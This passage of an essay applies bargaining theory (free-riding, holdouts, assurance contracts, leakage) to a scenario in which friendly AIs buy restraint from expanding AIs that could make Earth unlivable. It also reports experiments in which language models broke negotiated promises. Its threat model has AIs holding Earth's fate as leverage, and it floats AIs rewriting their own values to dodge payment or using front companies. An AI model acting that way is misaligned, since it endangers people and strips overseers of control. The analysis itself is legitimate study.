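In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues had six language models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, play a board game against copies of themselves. Two players, Red and Blue, each try to cross a grid of sixteen squares. To step on a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. Each player has two green chips, and the rest are red for Red and blue for Blue. A player who gets across earns 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

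On some of the boards, Red can cross without help but Blue can't. These boards are the closest to the Earth problem. A chip is worth only 5 points to Red, but one or two chips can raise Blue's score from nothing to about 70 points. Blue could easily offer Red enough to make helping worthwhile.

At first the models could only promise to pay for each other's steps, and nobody enforced the promises. On average, models failed to make 32% of the promised payments, either because they refused or because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1% for Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B. On the boards where Red needed no help, no model found a deal that left both players better off than if they had never interacted.

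Wyse and colleagues then let the models negotiate a contract before the game. The models chose which squares the contract would cover, and a program carried it out. A player who couldn't pay what it owed scored zero. With these contracts, the models earned 89% of the highest possible joint score, up from 77% without them. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell had found in 2023 that formal contracts helped agents trained by trial and error to cooperate, but Wyse and colleagues point out that those agents could only negotiate a number in a contract whose form was fixed in advance.

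Contracts in plain language did worse than having no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both got across 61% of the time without a contract, 79% of the time with one written as a program, and 46% of the time with one in plain language, which a separate model interpreted at each move. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and usually neither covered every square the players needed. But models with a plain-language contract were more likely to turn down further trades because they thought they already had a deal. An incomplete agreement about Earth could do harm in the same way if the friendly AIs stopped bargaining once they had signed it.

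On the boards where Red had the advantage, the automatic contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's, so Red was in effect helping for free. About half of these contracts had each player cover the same number of squares, much as the students had split their winnings evenly. Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models missed chances to bargain harder. The models did bargain harder when the contracts divided points instead of squares. On 39% of the boards where Red needed no help, only one player was to receive anything from the other, and a Red that made a take-it-or-leave-it demand came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

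These results come from two players and mostly a single game per board, so the exact figures may not mean much. The effect of enforcement is more believable, because the same models played the same boards with and without it. But the program could reduce a defaulter's score to zero, and no AI in the illustrative cast could do that to a seller with 9.9% of all resources.

### Would stronger AIs bargain the same way?

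More capable AIs will probably behave less like the generous students and more like the selfish traders in economic theory. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Language-model agents prompted to reason harder played more as the theory predicts than as people do.

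In some ways this would help the friendly AIs. McAdams suggests that people might refuse to pay a polluter because it seems unfair for someone to profit by threatening harm. A selfish seller wouldn't turn down a good price out of pride, and a friendly AI that cared mainly about keeping people alive might put up with the unfairness.

But selfish traders are worse at deals in which one side has to go first. Suppose a seller spends 5 units of resources on redesigning its factories to run cooler, because a friendly AI has promised it 8. After the redesign, holding back takes no more resources, so the friendly AI could offer only 1. A seller that expects this won't redesign anything. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One remedy is an option, a contract that gives one side the right to trade at a price fixed in advance, but the two sides might still renegotiate it after the seller has spent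 its resources.

People who played such a game behaved less selfishly than the theory predicts. The two language-model agents came closer to the theory, and the option failed to protect the investment. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* also cites 2026 experiments with supply contracts, in which agents reached efficient agreements but sometimes broke them when it suited them. The friendly AIs are in the most danger if they pay first. They could hand over half their factories for a year of restraint, and the seller could then ask for the other half.

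## Which of the friendly AIs would pay?

If one of the three friendly AIs bought a livable Earth, the other two would enjoy it without paying, which economists call free-riding. Each would therefore rather another paid, and the purchase might not happen even if all three thought it was worth the money.

### When one buyer can pay alone

Suppose N friendly AIs each value a livable Earth at v, and any one of them can buy it for C, which is less than v. They decide at the same time, without consulting each other. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, points out that neither paying nor refusing is always best. An AI should pay if no other AI will, and otherwise keep its money.

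A buyer that pays ends up with v − C for certain. If each of the others declines with probability q, all N − 1 of them decline with probability q^(N−1), so a buyer that keeps its money can expect v(1 − q^(N−1)). In a symmetric equilibrium, where every buyer follows the same strategy, these two amounts must be equal, or they would all switch to the better choice. That gives q^(N−1) = C/v, and the chance that nobody pays is

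q^N = (C/v)^(N/(N−1)).

| Price as a share of Earth's value to each buyer | 2 buyers | 3 buyers | 10 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 85% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.05% |

Adding buyers raises the chance of losing Earth, but never above C/v. So free-riding is a serious danger mainly when the price is a sizeable part of what Earth is worth to each buyer. In the cheapest case from earlier, where sellers lose a billionth of their wealth and charge only that, three buyers each willing to give up a thousandth of their wealth would fail about once in 190,000 tries.

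But the sellers may charge much more than that. Suppose they act together, lose almost nothing by holding back, and can set one final price, C, which they collect from every buyer that pays. With three buyers, their expected income is 3C(1 − √(C/v)), which is highest when C is four ninths of v. At that price, all three buyers decline 30% of the time. So if the sellers set the price, Earth can be lost to free-riding even when they would lose almost nothing by sparing it.

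Three AIs that can talk can easily settle who pays by letting a random number that all of them see pick one. Before the draw, each AI's expected payment is only a third of C. The chosen AI has no reason to back out if it believes the others won't pay. But it may doubt this and stall, hoping that one of the others will give in and pay. That hope is reasonable when the others care about eight billion people.

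The formula doesn't predict people's behavior well. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played the game once in groups of 3 to about 100. A higher cost reduced willingness to volunteer only in the smallest groups, and willingness didn't fall steadily as groups grew. AIs might behave more as theory predicts, as some language models did in the ultimatum game.

The friendly AIs don't need to draw lots if one of them is much larger or cares much more than the rest. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group is more likely to get a shared good if one member gains enough from it to pay for all of it. The equilibrium above wrongly predicts that the buyer who cares more will pay less often. If Earth is worth ten times the price to one buyer and twice the price to another, each must pay just often enough to make the other indifferent between paying and not paying, so the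 first pays half the time and the second 90% of the time. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2018) finds that real groups do better when their members differ, presumably because everyone can see who ought to act. But if the AI that cares most is expected to pay, each friendly AI has another reason to hide how much it cares.

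### When no buyer can pay alone

Some prices are too high for one friendly AI to pay alone. If the sellers discount the future at 5% a year, compensating them for a month's delay costs 40% of the three friendly AIs' combined wealth. If the three are equally rich, that is 120% of what each owns. Two could pay it with 60% of their wealth each, or all three with 40% each.

A very unequal division would help. If one friendly AI owned 0.8% of all resources and the others 0.1% each, the same bill would take half of the large one's wealth. The small ones together couldn't cover the bill, so the large one couldn't rely on them to pay it.

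If the buyers are equal, somebody has to organize a collection. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) ask who would take part. They argue that earlier accounts of the theorem overlooked that if an agreement is voluntary, agents must also be free to stay out of the negotiations. So they split the process into two stages. Each agent first decides independently whether to take part, and then those who do bargain efficiently.

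Suppose each of our three buyers values Earth at 70% of its own wealth. The table shows what each would gain, as a percentage of that wealth.

| Buyers at the meeting | Each attending buyer gains | Each absent buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | none absent |
| 2 | 10 | 70 |
| 1 or none | 0 | 0 |

If a buyer expects the other two to attend, it should stay away, because it gets 70 by staying away and only 30 by attending. If it expects only one of them to attend, it should go. They may settle into a pattern in which two attend and the third benefits without paying. But if they can't agree on which one stays away and all follow the same strategy, each attends with probability 1/3 in the equilibrium where any of them attend. The probability that at least two attend is then 7/27, so Earth is lost 74% of the time, although its total value to them is 75% higher than its price.

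The buyers may do better if they care less about Earth. Suppose Earth is worth only 50% of each buyer's wealth. Two buyers would no longer pay 60% each, so the purchase needs all three. A buyer that stays away now loses Earth, so each has a strong reason to come. Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes in their model ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. They add that even a very small transaction cost eliminates the efficient outcome. In our example, if attending takes a little effort, a buyer that doubts the others will come stays away. The purchase then fails, so the others also do better to stay away.

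Free-riding can also leave the buyers with some restraint, but too little. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) retells a four-player example from Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva. Each player has 100 units of money, and every unit that anyone contributes to a shared good is worth 0.4 to each of the four. If all contribute everything, each ends up with 160. If one stays out and the other three contribute everything, those three get 120 each and the one who stayed out gets 220. None of the three wants to leave too, because the remaining two would get back only 0.8 between them for each unit they gave, so they would stop contributing and everyone would be left with 100. The stable result is three contributors and one free-rider, who end up with 580 units in total instead of 640.

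*Confining the Coase Theorem* (Paltseva and Ellingsen) shows that when there are only two players, neither can free-ride by refusing to negotiate, because that leaves no agreement to free-ride on. With more than two, in some cases every reasonable equilibrium of the paper's model is inefficient. The proposed remedy is for the group to own some assets in common, so that no member can withhold its share. Friendly AIs could do this by putting part of their wealth into a joint fund before anyone knows the price of restraint, or, more drastically, by merging.

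Okada is more optimistic, because the players in his model can reopen the talks. Once three have agreed to pay, all four could still gain 60 units in total by bringing in the fourth. If they share this equally, each of the three gets 135 and the latecomer gets 235. He proves that if talks are unlikely to break down between rounds, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once, and that under some further conditions everyone joins eventually. But eventual agreement may come too late for Earth. The latecomer also gets 235 instead of the 160 it would have got by joining at the start, so it gains by waiting.

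The buyers can't charge latecomers that only care whether people live, because those AIs get what they want whenever people live, and nobody can withhold it from them. Even where charging is possible, it might not fix the problem. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, imagine two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Together they would buy the good one and gain 8 each. If one family refuses to help buy a cable, the other buys the poor one alone and later sells the first family access for 10. The family that refused gains 10 and the one that bought the cable gains 5, even though the owner could have denied the other access.

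All of this depends on a party being able to refuse to listen to offers. Ellingsen and Paltseva think that assumption is uncontroversial, but they are less sure that a party that stays away can't make its own offer first. Refusing might be easier for an AI than for a neighbour, since an AI could disable the channel through which offers arrive.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) reports a laboratory test of Dixit and Olson's game in which people cooperated more than the theory predicts, especially in larger groups, though they fell short of full efficiency. Letting them talk beforehand made little difference. The way a group sets its terms may matter more. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that asking less of members didn't attract more of them, but that groups did much better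 when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became the minimum for everyone. Under that rule, no member has to pay more than it offered. The rule works better when restraint can be bought in varying amounts than when it has a fixed price. If our three buyers proposed 45%, 40% and 30% of their wealth, each would have to pay only 30%. Together they would raise 90% of one buyer's wealth, which is less than the 120% they need.

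### Many buyers with secrets

There might be far more than three buyers, because a friendly AI could be thousands of separately owned agents, each with its own view of what Earth is worth. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs every agent's consent, when each agent privately knows what a yes is worth to it. It proves that if these values are independent of one another, then under mild conditions the chance of an efficient yes falls to zero as the number of agents grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

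Suppose there are 1,000 agents, Earth is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 units to each, and the price is 1,500 units. Their combined value will almost certainly be near 2,000, so they ought to buy. But an agent that values Earth at 3 knows its answer will hardly ever decide the outcome, so it says 1 to avoid being charged more. The organizer can keep these agents honest only by charging them barely more than the others. Agents that value Earth at 1 won't pay more than 1, so the organizer collects about 1,000 units and the purchase fails.

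If the price were 900 units, the organizer could charge each AI 0.9 without asking what Earth is worth to it, and they would all agree. A low price removes most of the difficulty here, as it does when a buyer and a seller keep secrets from each other.

The condition that values are independent also matters, because friendly AIs that came out of similar training might value Earth similarly. An organizer could then compare their answers and be suspicious of any AI that claimed to care much less than similarly trained ones.

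### Pledges with a refund

A buyer may hold back because it expects to free-ride, or because it fears wasting its money on a collection that falls short. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates these motives with the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. Work on a dike that is too low is wasted. If the mayor promises to start only when enough people have volunteered, nobody risks wasting their effort, but each person can still hope that enough others will volunteer. If the mayor waits until everyone has volunteered, nobody can free-ride either. This arrangement is an assurance contract, in which a pledge binds only if enough others make it.

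Even so, the townspeople may all stay at home because they expect each other to. With 25 people, Tabarrok counts over 33 million equilibria, and they build the dike in only one of them. He therefore has an organizer promise a small bonus to everyone who signed if the collection fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes an $80 pledge towards something worth $100 to each signer. By signing, you gain $20 if the others sign and the bonus if they don't. When the contract requires everyone to sign, signing is the better choice whatever you expect the others to do, and if they all see this, the organizer never pays a bonus. Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract. Cato Unbound also reports a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

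This contract should work for the three friendly AIs that value Earth at half their wealth, as long as somebody trustworthy funds the bonus. A seller eager to sell might do it, and the contract could also wait for every seller to sign. It works less well for the three that value Earth at 70% of their wealth. If one of them refuses, the contract fails, but the other two would each still gain 10% of their wealth by making a smaller deal between themselves. The one that refused knows this and expects to get the full 70% without paying. So the signers also have to promise never to buy Earth without the third, and buyers who care about people would hate to keep that promise.

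The contract also works less well when people keep secret how much they value the good. When each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, Tabarrok finds that the organizer makes the most profit by requiring about half of the people to sign, and the collection then succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* calculates that the money these contracts can raise grows only with the square root of the number of beneficiaries, so a hundred times as many people would give only ten times as much. This applies when it is hard to find many people who are certain to value the good above some minimum. The paper suggests that advanced AI might do better by predicting what each agent wants and reading its code.

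Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) doubts that voluntary contracts could pay for things that many people value for moral reasons, even in a society with superintelligence. A contract that everyone must sign fails easily. If each person has a 1% chance of refusing by mistake, a contract with three people succeeds 97% of the time, but one with 1,000 succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Requiring only 90% of them to sign lets people free-ride again. In one of Forethought's examples, 1,000 people can each pledge $1 and get at least $9 worth of benefit if 900 sign. The contract succeeds only about a third of the time, because each person's signature matters only if exactly 899 others sign. The organizer pays signers a bonus if the contract fails, but this doesn't help much, since people refuse in the hope that it will succeed without them.

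Forethought also describes a way to free-ride that humans don't have. An AI that expects a collection could rewrite itself to stop caring about Earth. The organizer would then have no reason to ask it for money, the others would pay, and Earth would survive, as the AI originally wanted. But if every AI does this, none will be left to pay. The organizer could announce in advance that every AI that ever cared must sign the contract, but an AI that moved first could make that announcement pointless. Forethought concludes that a government with the power to tax is probably the best answer. Friendly AIs could set up a small one among themselves, but they would have to agree on its powers before each saw a chance to let the others pay.

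### Buyers that think alike

Copies of the same AI might not need a contract. If they have the same goals, and those goals concern the world rather than themselves, none of them minds which one pays. A copy that wants people to live and diseases to disappear gains nothing by leaving another copy to pay, because that copy would have spent the money on the same things. Buyers have a reason to free-ride only if each has a use for its wealth that the others don't share. Copies could develop such uses if each wanted to protect its own factories, or if they had worked apart for years.

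Buyers with different goals may still expect to choose alike if they reason in the same way. Forethought describes an argument from evidential decision theory, which recommends the choice that would be the best news about the world. An AI that decides to pay or to free-ride learns that others like it have probably decided the same, so it can't expect to free-ride while they pay.

This argument is stronger when the choices are more closely linked. In the example with four players who have 100 units each, let c be the increase in each other player's chance of contributing if you contribute. Each unit you contribute returns 0.4 to you, and the other three players add 1.2c on average, so contributing is worthwhile if 0.4 + 1.2c is more than 1, which requires c to be above 50%. With 1,000 buyers who each get back 0.01 of every unit, c only has to be above about 10%. The link matters more in large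 groups, where contracts work worst.

An AI that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't affect whether the others pay, so it would reject this argument and keep its money. The argument also fails for an AI that has reason to think it is unusual, perhaps because it is much wealthier than the others. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs, which read one another's code, would link the AIs' choices more firmly than resemblance does. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, study contracts that similarly refer to one another and are void unless they all agree. A friendly AI could pledge a third of the price on condition that the other two make the same pledge.

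### Buyers that want different things

So far we have assumed that all the buyers want the same Earth. An earlier Forethought essay warns that such agreement can be shallow. People with very different worldviews all favour health, wealth and autonomy, partly because these are useful for almost any goal, but they may stop agreeing once they can pursue their goals directly. Similarly, friendly AIs might agree that humans should survive but disagree about whether that means people outdoors under the Sun, people in shelters, or uploads.

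Suppose keeping Earth livable costs 12 units and uploading everyone costs 1. Friendly AIs A and B each value a livable Earth at 10. A values the uploads at 8, and B values them at nothing. Neither AI alone would pay for Earth, but A would buy the uploads and gain 7. If they bought Earth together, their combined gain would be 8, because Earth is worth 20 to them in total. A will agree only if it still gains at least 7, so it will pay no more than 3. B then has to pay at least 9, which it would accept because Earth is worth 10 to it.

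The AI that insists on a living Earth thus pays most of the cost. A would therefore have a reason to claim that uploads satisfy it even if they didn't, and B couldn't easily tell whether the claim was true. If A actually valued uploads at 9.5, the uploads alone would give a gain of 8.5, more than A and B would gain together from Earth. A would then pay at most 1.5 units towards Earth and B at most 10. That is half a unit too little, so the people outdoors would lose their planet.

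## Could one AI that refuses to sell block the deal?

Even if the friendly AIs agree on what to buy and how to split the cost, a seller may turn them down. If one of the ten expanding AIs can overheat the Earth alone, restraint by the other nine won't keep it livable. A seller that knows this can refuse or delay to get more, which economists call holding out. Property developers face the same problem when they need every plot along the route of a new road.

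### Paying one seller at a time

*Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) shows that holdouts can stop a worthwhile purchase even if nobody has secrets and bargaining costs nothing. In the paper's model, a buyer deals with identical owners one after another. The buyer and each owner split the remaining gain equally, and every sale is final.

Suppose that a livable Earth is worth 100 to the friendly AIs, who bargain as one buyer, and that holding back costs each seller 1. It is easiest to start with the last seller. By then the buyer has paid all the others and can't get that money back even if the last deal fails, so the earlier payments don't affect the bargaining. The deal produces a gain of 99, which is the value of Earth minus the seller's cost. The two sides split the gain evenly, so each gets 49.5 and the price is 50.5.

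An agreement with the second-to-last seller is worth only 49.5 to the buyer, because the buyer still has to make a deal with the last seller. Subtracting the seller's cost of 1 leaves 48.5 to split, so the buyer gets 24.25. Each additional seller reduces the buyer's gain by another 1 and then halves what remains.

| Sellers needed | What the buyer expects to gain before paying anyone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 |
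| 2 | 24.25 |
| 3 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 |
| 7 or more | nothing, because it doesn't buy |

With six sellers, the first receives about 1.6 and the last 50.5. With seven, the buyer never begins, because paying the first seller would leave it in a position worth only 0.6, and that seller wants at least 1. Ten sellers would all keep expanding, even though they would lose only 10 in total by selling.

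If n sellers each lose R by showing restraint, and their restraint is worthless to the buyer until all of them have sold, the buyer will start buying only if Earth is worth at least (2ⁿ − 1)R to it. For ten sellers that is 1,023R, or about 102 times their combined loss. Under the lowest cost estimate, the friendly AIs would pay up to 10,000 times the sellers' combined loss, so they could meet this condition. But the ten sellers would then collect 99.9% of that maximum. If the same combined loss were spread over 18 or more sellers, the purchase would fail even under that estimate.

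Miceli and Segerson note that private developers commonly use secret buying agents to hide the size of a project. Friendly AIs could likewise use front companies to pay other AIs for restraint, but a seller that saw its rivals' factories cooling down one by one would probably guess why.

### One contract for all ten

The last seller has so much power because the earlier payments are final. Miceli and Segerson find that the problem disappears if the buyer can cancel its earlier purchases when a later one fails, or if it has bought only options, which it can leave unused. A buyer that fails with the last seller then loses nothing it has already paid. The buyer and the n sellers share the gain equally, and each gets

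(V − nR) ÷ (n + 1),

where V is what Earth is worth to the buyer. With ten sellers, that is 90 ÷ 11, or about 8.2 each. Every seller receives 9.2, and the buyer pays 91.8 in total. A single contingent contract, which binds nobody until all ten have signed, has the same effect.

A seller gains nothing by signing last if the other prices are fixed. Suppose nine sellers have signed for about 9.2 each, payable only if the tenth signs. That commits 82.6 of the buyer's 100, so the buyer and the tenth seller have 17.4 to bargain over. After subtracting the seller's cost of 1, they split the remaining 16.4 equally, and the tenth seller gains 8.2, the same as the others. But if the tenth could reopen the other prices, it could ask the nine to give up part of their gains to save the deal. To prevent this, the buyer would have to keep refusing to reopen them while the oceans warmed, and an AI that cares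 about people might give in.

The sellers could make the deal simpler by appointing one negotiator. The buyer would then split 90 with that negotiator and keep 45, while each seller would gain only 4.5. So the sellers have a reason to stay separate, even though this makes them more likely to end up with no deal.

Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. Collins and Isaac's *Holdout* (2012) found that holdouts reliably caused large losses, and tested contingent contracts as a remedy. Winn and McCarter's *Who's Holding Out?* found that much of the loss came from buyers who offered too little, a problem no form of contract will fix.

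A contract that needs everyone's signature can also fail because each seller expects another to refuse. For buyers, Tabarrok proposed a bonus paid to those who signed if the deal falls through, and this may work for sellers too. He tested it in an experiment with Cason and Zubrickas, which he summarizes in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026). By the second half of the sessions, owners who were offered a bonus made 35% more sales, and the project got enough sales to go ahead nearly twice as often. Owners in that game could earn more by refusing while others sold. Sellers don't have that temptation when a single refusal ends the deal, so a bonus should more easily persuade them to sign.

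### Groups that break away

Some agreements break up even after everyone has signed, because the game, like the one in which three players share $12, has an empty core. In 1981, the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen gave an example with two factories, A and B, that pollute a laundry, C. Together, the three firms earn the most, $40,000, if C pays both factories to close. But as pairs, A and B could earn $15,000, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000.

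If the firms divide the $40,000 so that A gets $4,750, B gets $9,750 and C gets $25,500, B and C have $35,250 between them, but they could earn $36,000 by dropping A. Under any other division, some pair could also earn more by dropping the third firm. The three pairs could earn $15,000, $31,000 and $36,000 on their own. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so giving every pair at least what it could earn alone would take half the sum of those amounts, or $41,000, which is more than the firms have to divide. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would keep breaking their agreements forever. Coase accepted the arithmetic but disagreed about what the firms would do. Penalty clauses can keep firms in such a deal if somebody enforces them.

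If saving Earth takes every seller, the deal for Earth doesn't have this weakness, since no smaller group could save the planet and share the gain. The danger comes from other things the AIs could do together. Suppose three of them are equally strong, and any two could seize the third's property. However they divide the property, some pair could get more by turning on the third. Promises about Earth that depended on such an alliance would last only as long as the alliance did.

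### Promises that change the game

An AI could publish a binding offer to pay others if they act in a certain way, instead of negotiating a joint contract. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) study what happens when everyone can make such offers before acting. They find that with one polluter and one victim, the offers lead to an efficient level of pollution, as Coase argued.

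Okada puts numbers on their example of a steel mill and a laundry. At full output, the mill earns 1 and the laundry nothing. At half output, the mill earns 0.75 and the laundry 0.5. The laundry therefore promises the mill 0.25 for halving its output and keeps the other 0.25, which is the entire gain. If the contract needed both signatures, the mill could hold out for half of the gain, and the laundry would keep only 0.125. So a friendly AI facing a single seller would rather publish an offer than negotiate, as long as the seller believed the AI wouldn't raise the offer later.

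Side payments can do harm when both parties have something to contribute. Suppose two friendly AIs can each build a shield for the Earth at a cost of 5. The first shield is worth 4 to each of them, and the second is worth 3. If both build, each gains 2. If only one builds, it loses 1 and the other gains 4, so without payments neither builds.

They could fix this by each promising to pay the other 2 for building a shield. But if one of them has made that promise, the other gains more by promising to pay its partner slightly more than 1 for every shield, whoever builds it. The AI that makes this offer won't build a shield itself, because it would then have to pay its partner extra, but the payment is just enough to make building one worthwhile for the partner. The AI that made the offer ends up with almost 3 instead of 2, but together they gain only 3 instead of 4.

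Jackson and Wilkie show that good outcomes are easier to reach with three or more players, because each can use promises to commit itself. An AI could promise every other AI a huge sum, M, if it ever overheated the Earth. With only two players, the second could cancel this by promising to pay M back. With thirteen, an AI that wanted to cancel it alone would have to pay back 12M while receiving only M. But a seller could hold out the same way, by promising the other twelve a fortune if it ever sold for less than 50. Only all twelve together could release it, by agreeing to return the money. Jackson and Wilkie also prove that, with three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game survives when side payments become possible, so if the AIs would have ruined the Earth without side payments, they may still do so.

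Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, propose that players promise payments over several rounds. Each player can add only a small pledge per round, and the pledging continues only if everyone agrees. In one example, one player would gain 10 and the other would lose 3 if both switched to a new plan. The first player adds 1 to its pledge in each of six rounds, so it finishes with 4 and the other with 3. If either departs from the schedule, both go back to the old plan, where they get nothing. The threat to return to the old plan stays credible because no single pledge is big enough to make that plan unworkable.

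Geffner and colleagues prove that, except in some degenerate cases, this method can reach any outcome that has the highest possible total and leaves everyone better off than before. AIs could run thousands of rounds quickly. But the proof doesn't guarantee that they will settle on such an outcome, and any one of them can stop the pledging at any time.

### Sellers that no payment would satisfy

Miceli and Segerson cite Steven Shavell's distinction between strategic holdouts, who ask for more than their property is worth to them, and honest holdouts, who value their property more than the buyer expected. The better contract works only on strategic holdouts.

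An expanding AI could be an honest holdout because it values Earth's matter for its own sake. If it just wants a large amount of rock, it might accept Venus, which has about four fifths of Earth's mass. If its goal is specifically about Earth, it won't accept a substitute. It can block the deal even if it values Earth less than the buyers do. If it would lose 95 by leaving Earth alone and the other nine sellers would lose 1 each, the total is 104, but the friendly AIs would pay at most 100.

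An AI that wants people dead would be even harder to make a deal with, because it wants to prevent exactly what the buyers want. It may accept a deal if it also wants galaxies, but it could demand more than the friendly AIs own.

The more common such AIs are, the more likely one is to block the deal. If each of the ten sellers independently had a 1% chance of refusing every affordable price, there would be a 90% chance that all ten would sell. At 10% each, that would fall to 35%. The chances may not be independent, since AIs trained in similar ways could all share the same strange attachment to the Earth, or all lack it.

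The buyers may not be able to tell the two kinds of holdout apart. They could keep raising the price to see whether the seller gives in, but a strategic seller that expected this would keep refusing. Human governments can force either kind to sell through eminent domain. In Winn and McCarter's experiment, participants lost 19.4% of the possible gains when buyers could force a sale. Some of the loss came from spending money to influence the official price, and some from forcing out owners who valued their property more than the buyer did.

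No government has authority over the AIs in this scenario. But the other nine sellers together own nine times as much as the one that refuses, so the friendly AIs might pay them to contain it.

### When the buyers can spare a seller

If Earth can tolerate the pollution from one seller that refuses the deal, the buyers don't need all ten to sign. Suppose the ten sellers have equal shares of the industry on Earth, their combined energy use starts at humanity's present level, and each doubles its industry every year unless it signs a contract to stop growing. The table shows when their waste heat would reach the 0.7 K limit.

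| Sellers that keep growing | Years until the limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 9.2 |

Buying out nine of the ten AIs thus delays the Earth's overheating by only about three years. That is enough only if the tenth has moved its growth into space by then.

One AI's refusal may do less harm when the deal is about sunlight. If that AI owned a tenth of a finished Dyson swarm, spread evenly around the Sun, and refused to leave a gap, the Earth would lose about a tenth of its daylight. Harvests would suffer, but people could probably survive. A refusal would do the most harm if the AI wanted to take the Earth apart for its rock, because one AI could dismantle the whole planet.

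Having a seller to spare should also lower the price. If the friendly AIs need any nine of the ten sellers, they can replace one that asks too much with the one they left out. Competition should push the price down towards each seller's cost of 1, so the friendly AIs would pay about 9 in total instead of 91.8. Winn and McCarter saw something similar when they gave buyers a second, less valuable plot to use instead. Delay fell by 35.7%, and the buyers almost never failed to assemble the land.

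Restraint that has some value before the last seller signs also makes it safer to buy from one seller at a time. If each seller's restraint is worth v to the buyer even when the others refuse, Miceli and Segerson's condition becomes

V ≥ nR + (2ⁿ − 1 − n)(R − v).

With ten sellers, V = 100 and R = 1, the buyer begins only if v is at least 0.91. So each seller's restraint on its own has to be worth nearly what it costs.

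But in a race, a seller may want to be the one left out, because it would gain on the rivals that paused. So each seller might wait for the other nine to sign, just as each buyer hopes another will pay.

### Leakage

An AI that refuses to sell may also grow faster because its rivals hold back. Economists call this leakage, a familiar worry about climate treaties. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, explains that when a group of countries cuts its emissions, world prices change and other countries typically emit more. According to Kellogg Insight, fossil fuels get cheaper for countries outside the group, and factories may also move there to escape the rules.

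Suppose that the expanding AIs burn a fuel dug out of the Earth, and that digging costs steadily more as they use up the easy deposits. At a price of p, miners supply 10p units and the AIs buy 100 − 10p, so the price settles at 5 and the AIs burn 50 units. The friendly AIs then pay half of them to stop, which reduces demand to 50 − 5p. The price falls to about 3.3, and the other half burn about 33 units instead of 25. A third of the 25 units that the friendly AIs paid to save are therefore burned anyway, by the AIs that didn't sign the deal.

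The same could happen with land, metals or launch sites on Earth. Paying sellers to hold back would then partly subsidize those that refused the payment, and the more the others held back, the more they would gain by refusing.

### Buying the deposits

Harstad's remedy is to buy the deposits and leave them in the ground. As Kellogg Insight describes it, the countries that want less pollution would start with the deposits most expensive to exploit. These are cheap to buy because their owners would make little profit by digging.

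In the fuel example, the friendly AIs could buy the deposits that cost between 2.5 and 5 a unit to dig, which hold 25 units. If half of the AIs stop buying fuel and half of the fuel is off the market, the price stays at 5, so the other AIs still burn 25 units and there is no leakage. The owners of those deposits would otherwise have made a total profit of about 31, so they would accept no less. For the 25 units that are easiest to dig, the owners would want at least 94.

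Harstad finds that leakage disappears once the market for deposits clears, meaning that nobody has a profitable trade left to make. A few isolated deals may not be enough. *Buy coal?*, an earlier version of the paper, warns that one-off sales between two countries may happen too often or too seldom.

Refusals could be less of a problem if the friendly AIs owned fuel deposits. An expanding AI that won't sign a deal, or a newcomer, can't burn fuel it doesn't have. The friendly AIs also don't need any particular deposit, so an owner who asks too much can't block them as easily as the last seller in the sequential example could.

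But the plan works only if the sellers depend on something scarce that the friendly AIs can buy and guard. If an AI ran its factories on hydrogen from seawater, no buyer could own enough of the ocean to cut off its fuel. A stronger AI could also dig up a deposit without permission, much as the gold miners took over claims that nobody was working.

Ecuador tried to sell this kind of restraint through its Yasuní-ITT Initiative, asking other countries for money to leave oil under a rainforest. It gave up the scheme in 2013, having collected only a small part of what it had asked for. Mongabay (2012) had suggested that Ecuador might do better to rent out the deposit for an annual payment than to seek one lump sum. Renting would suit the friendly AIs, because they could stop paying the other nine sellers if one seller's refusal made the rest of the restraint worthless.

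## Would payment attract threats and new polluters?

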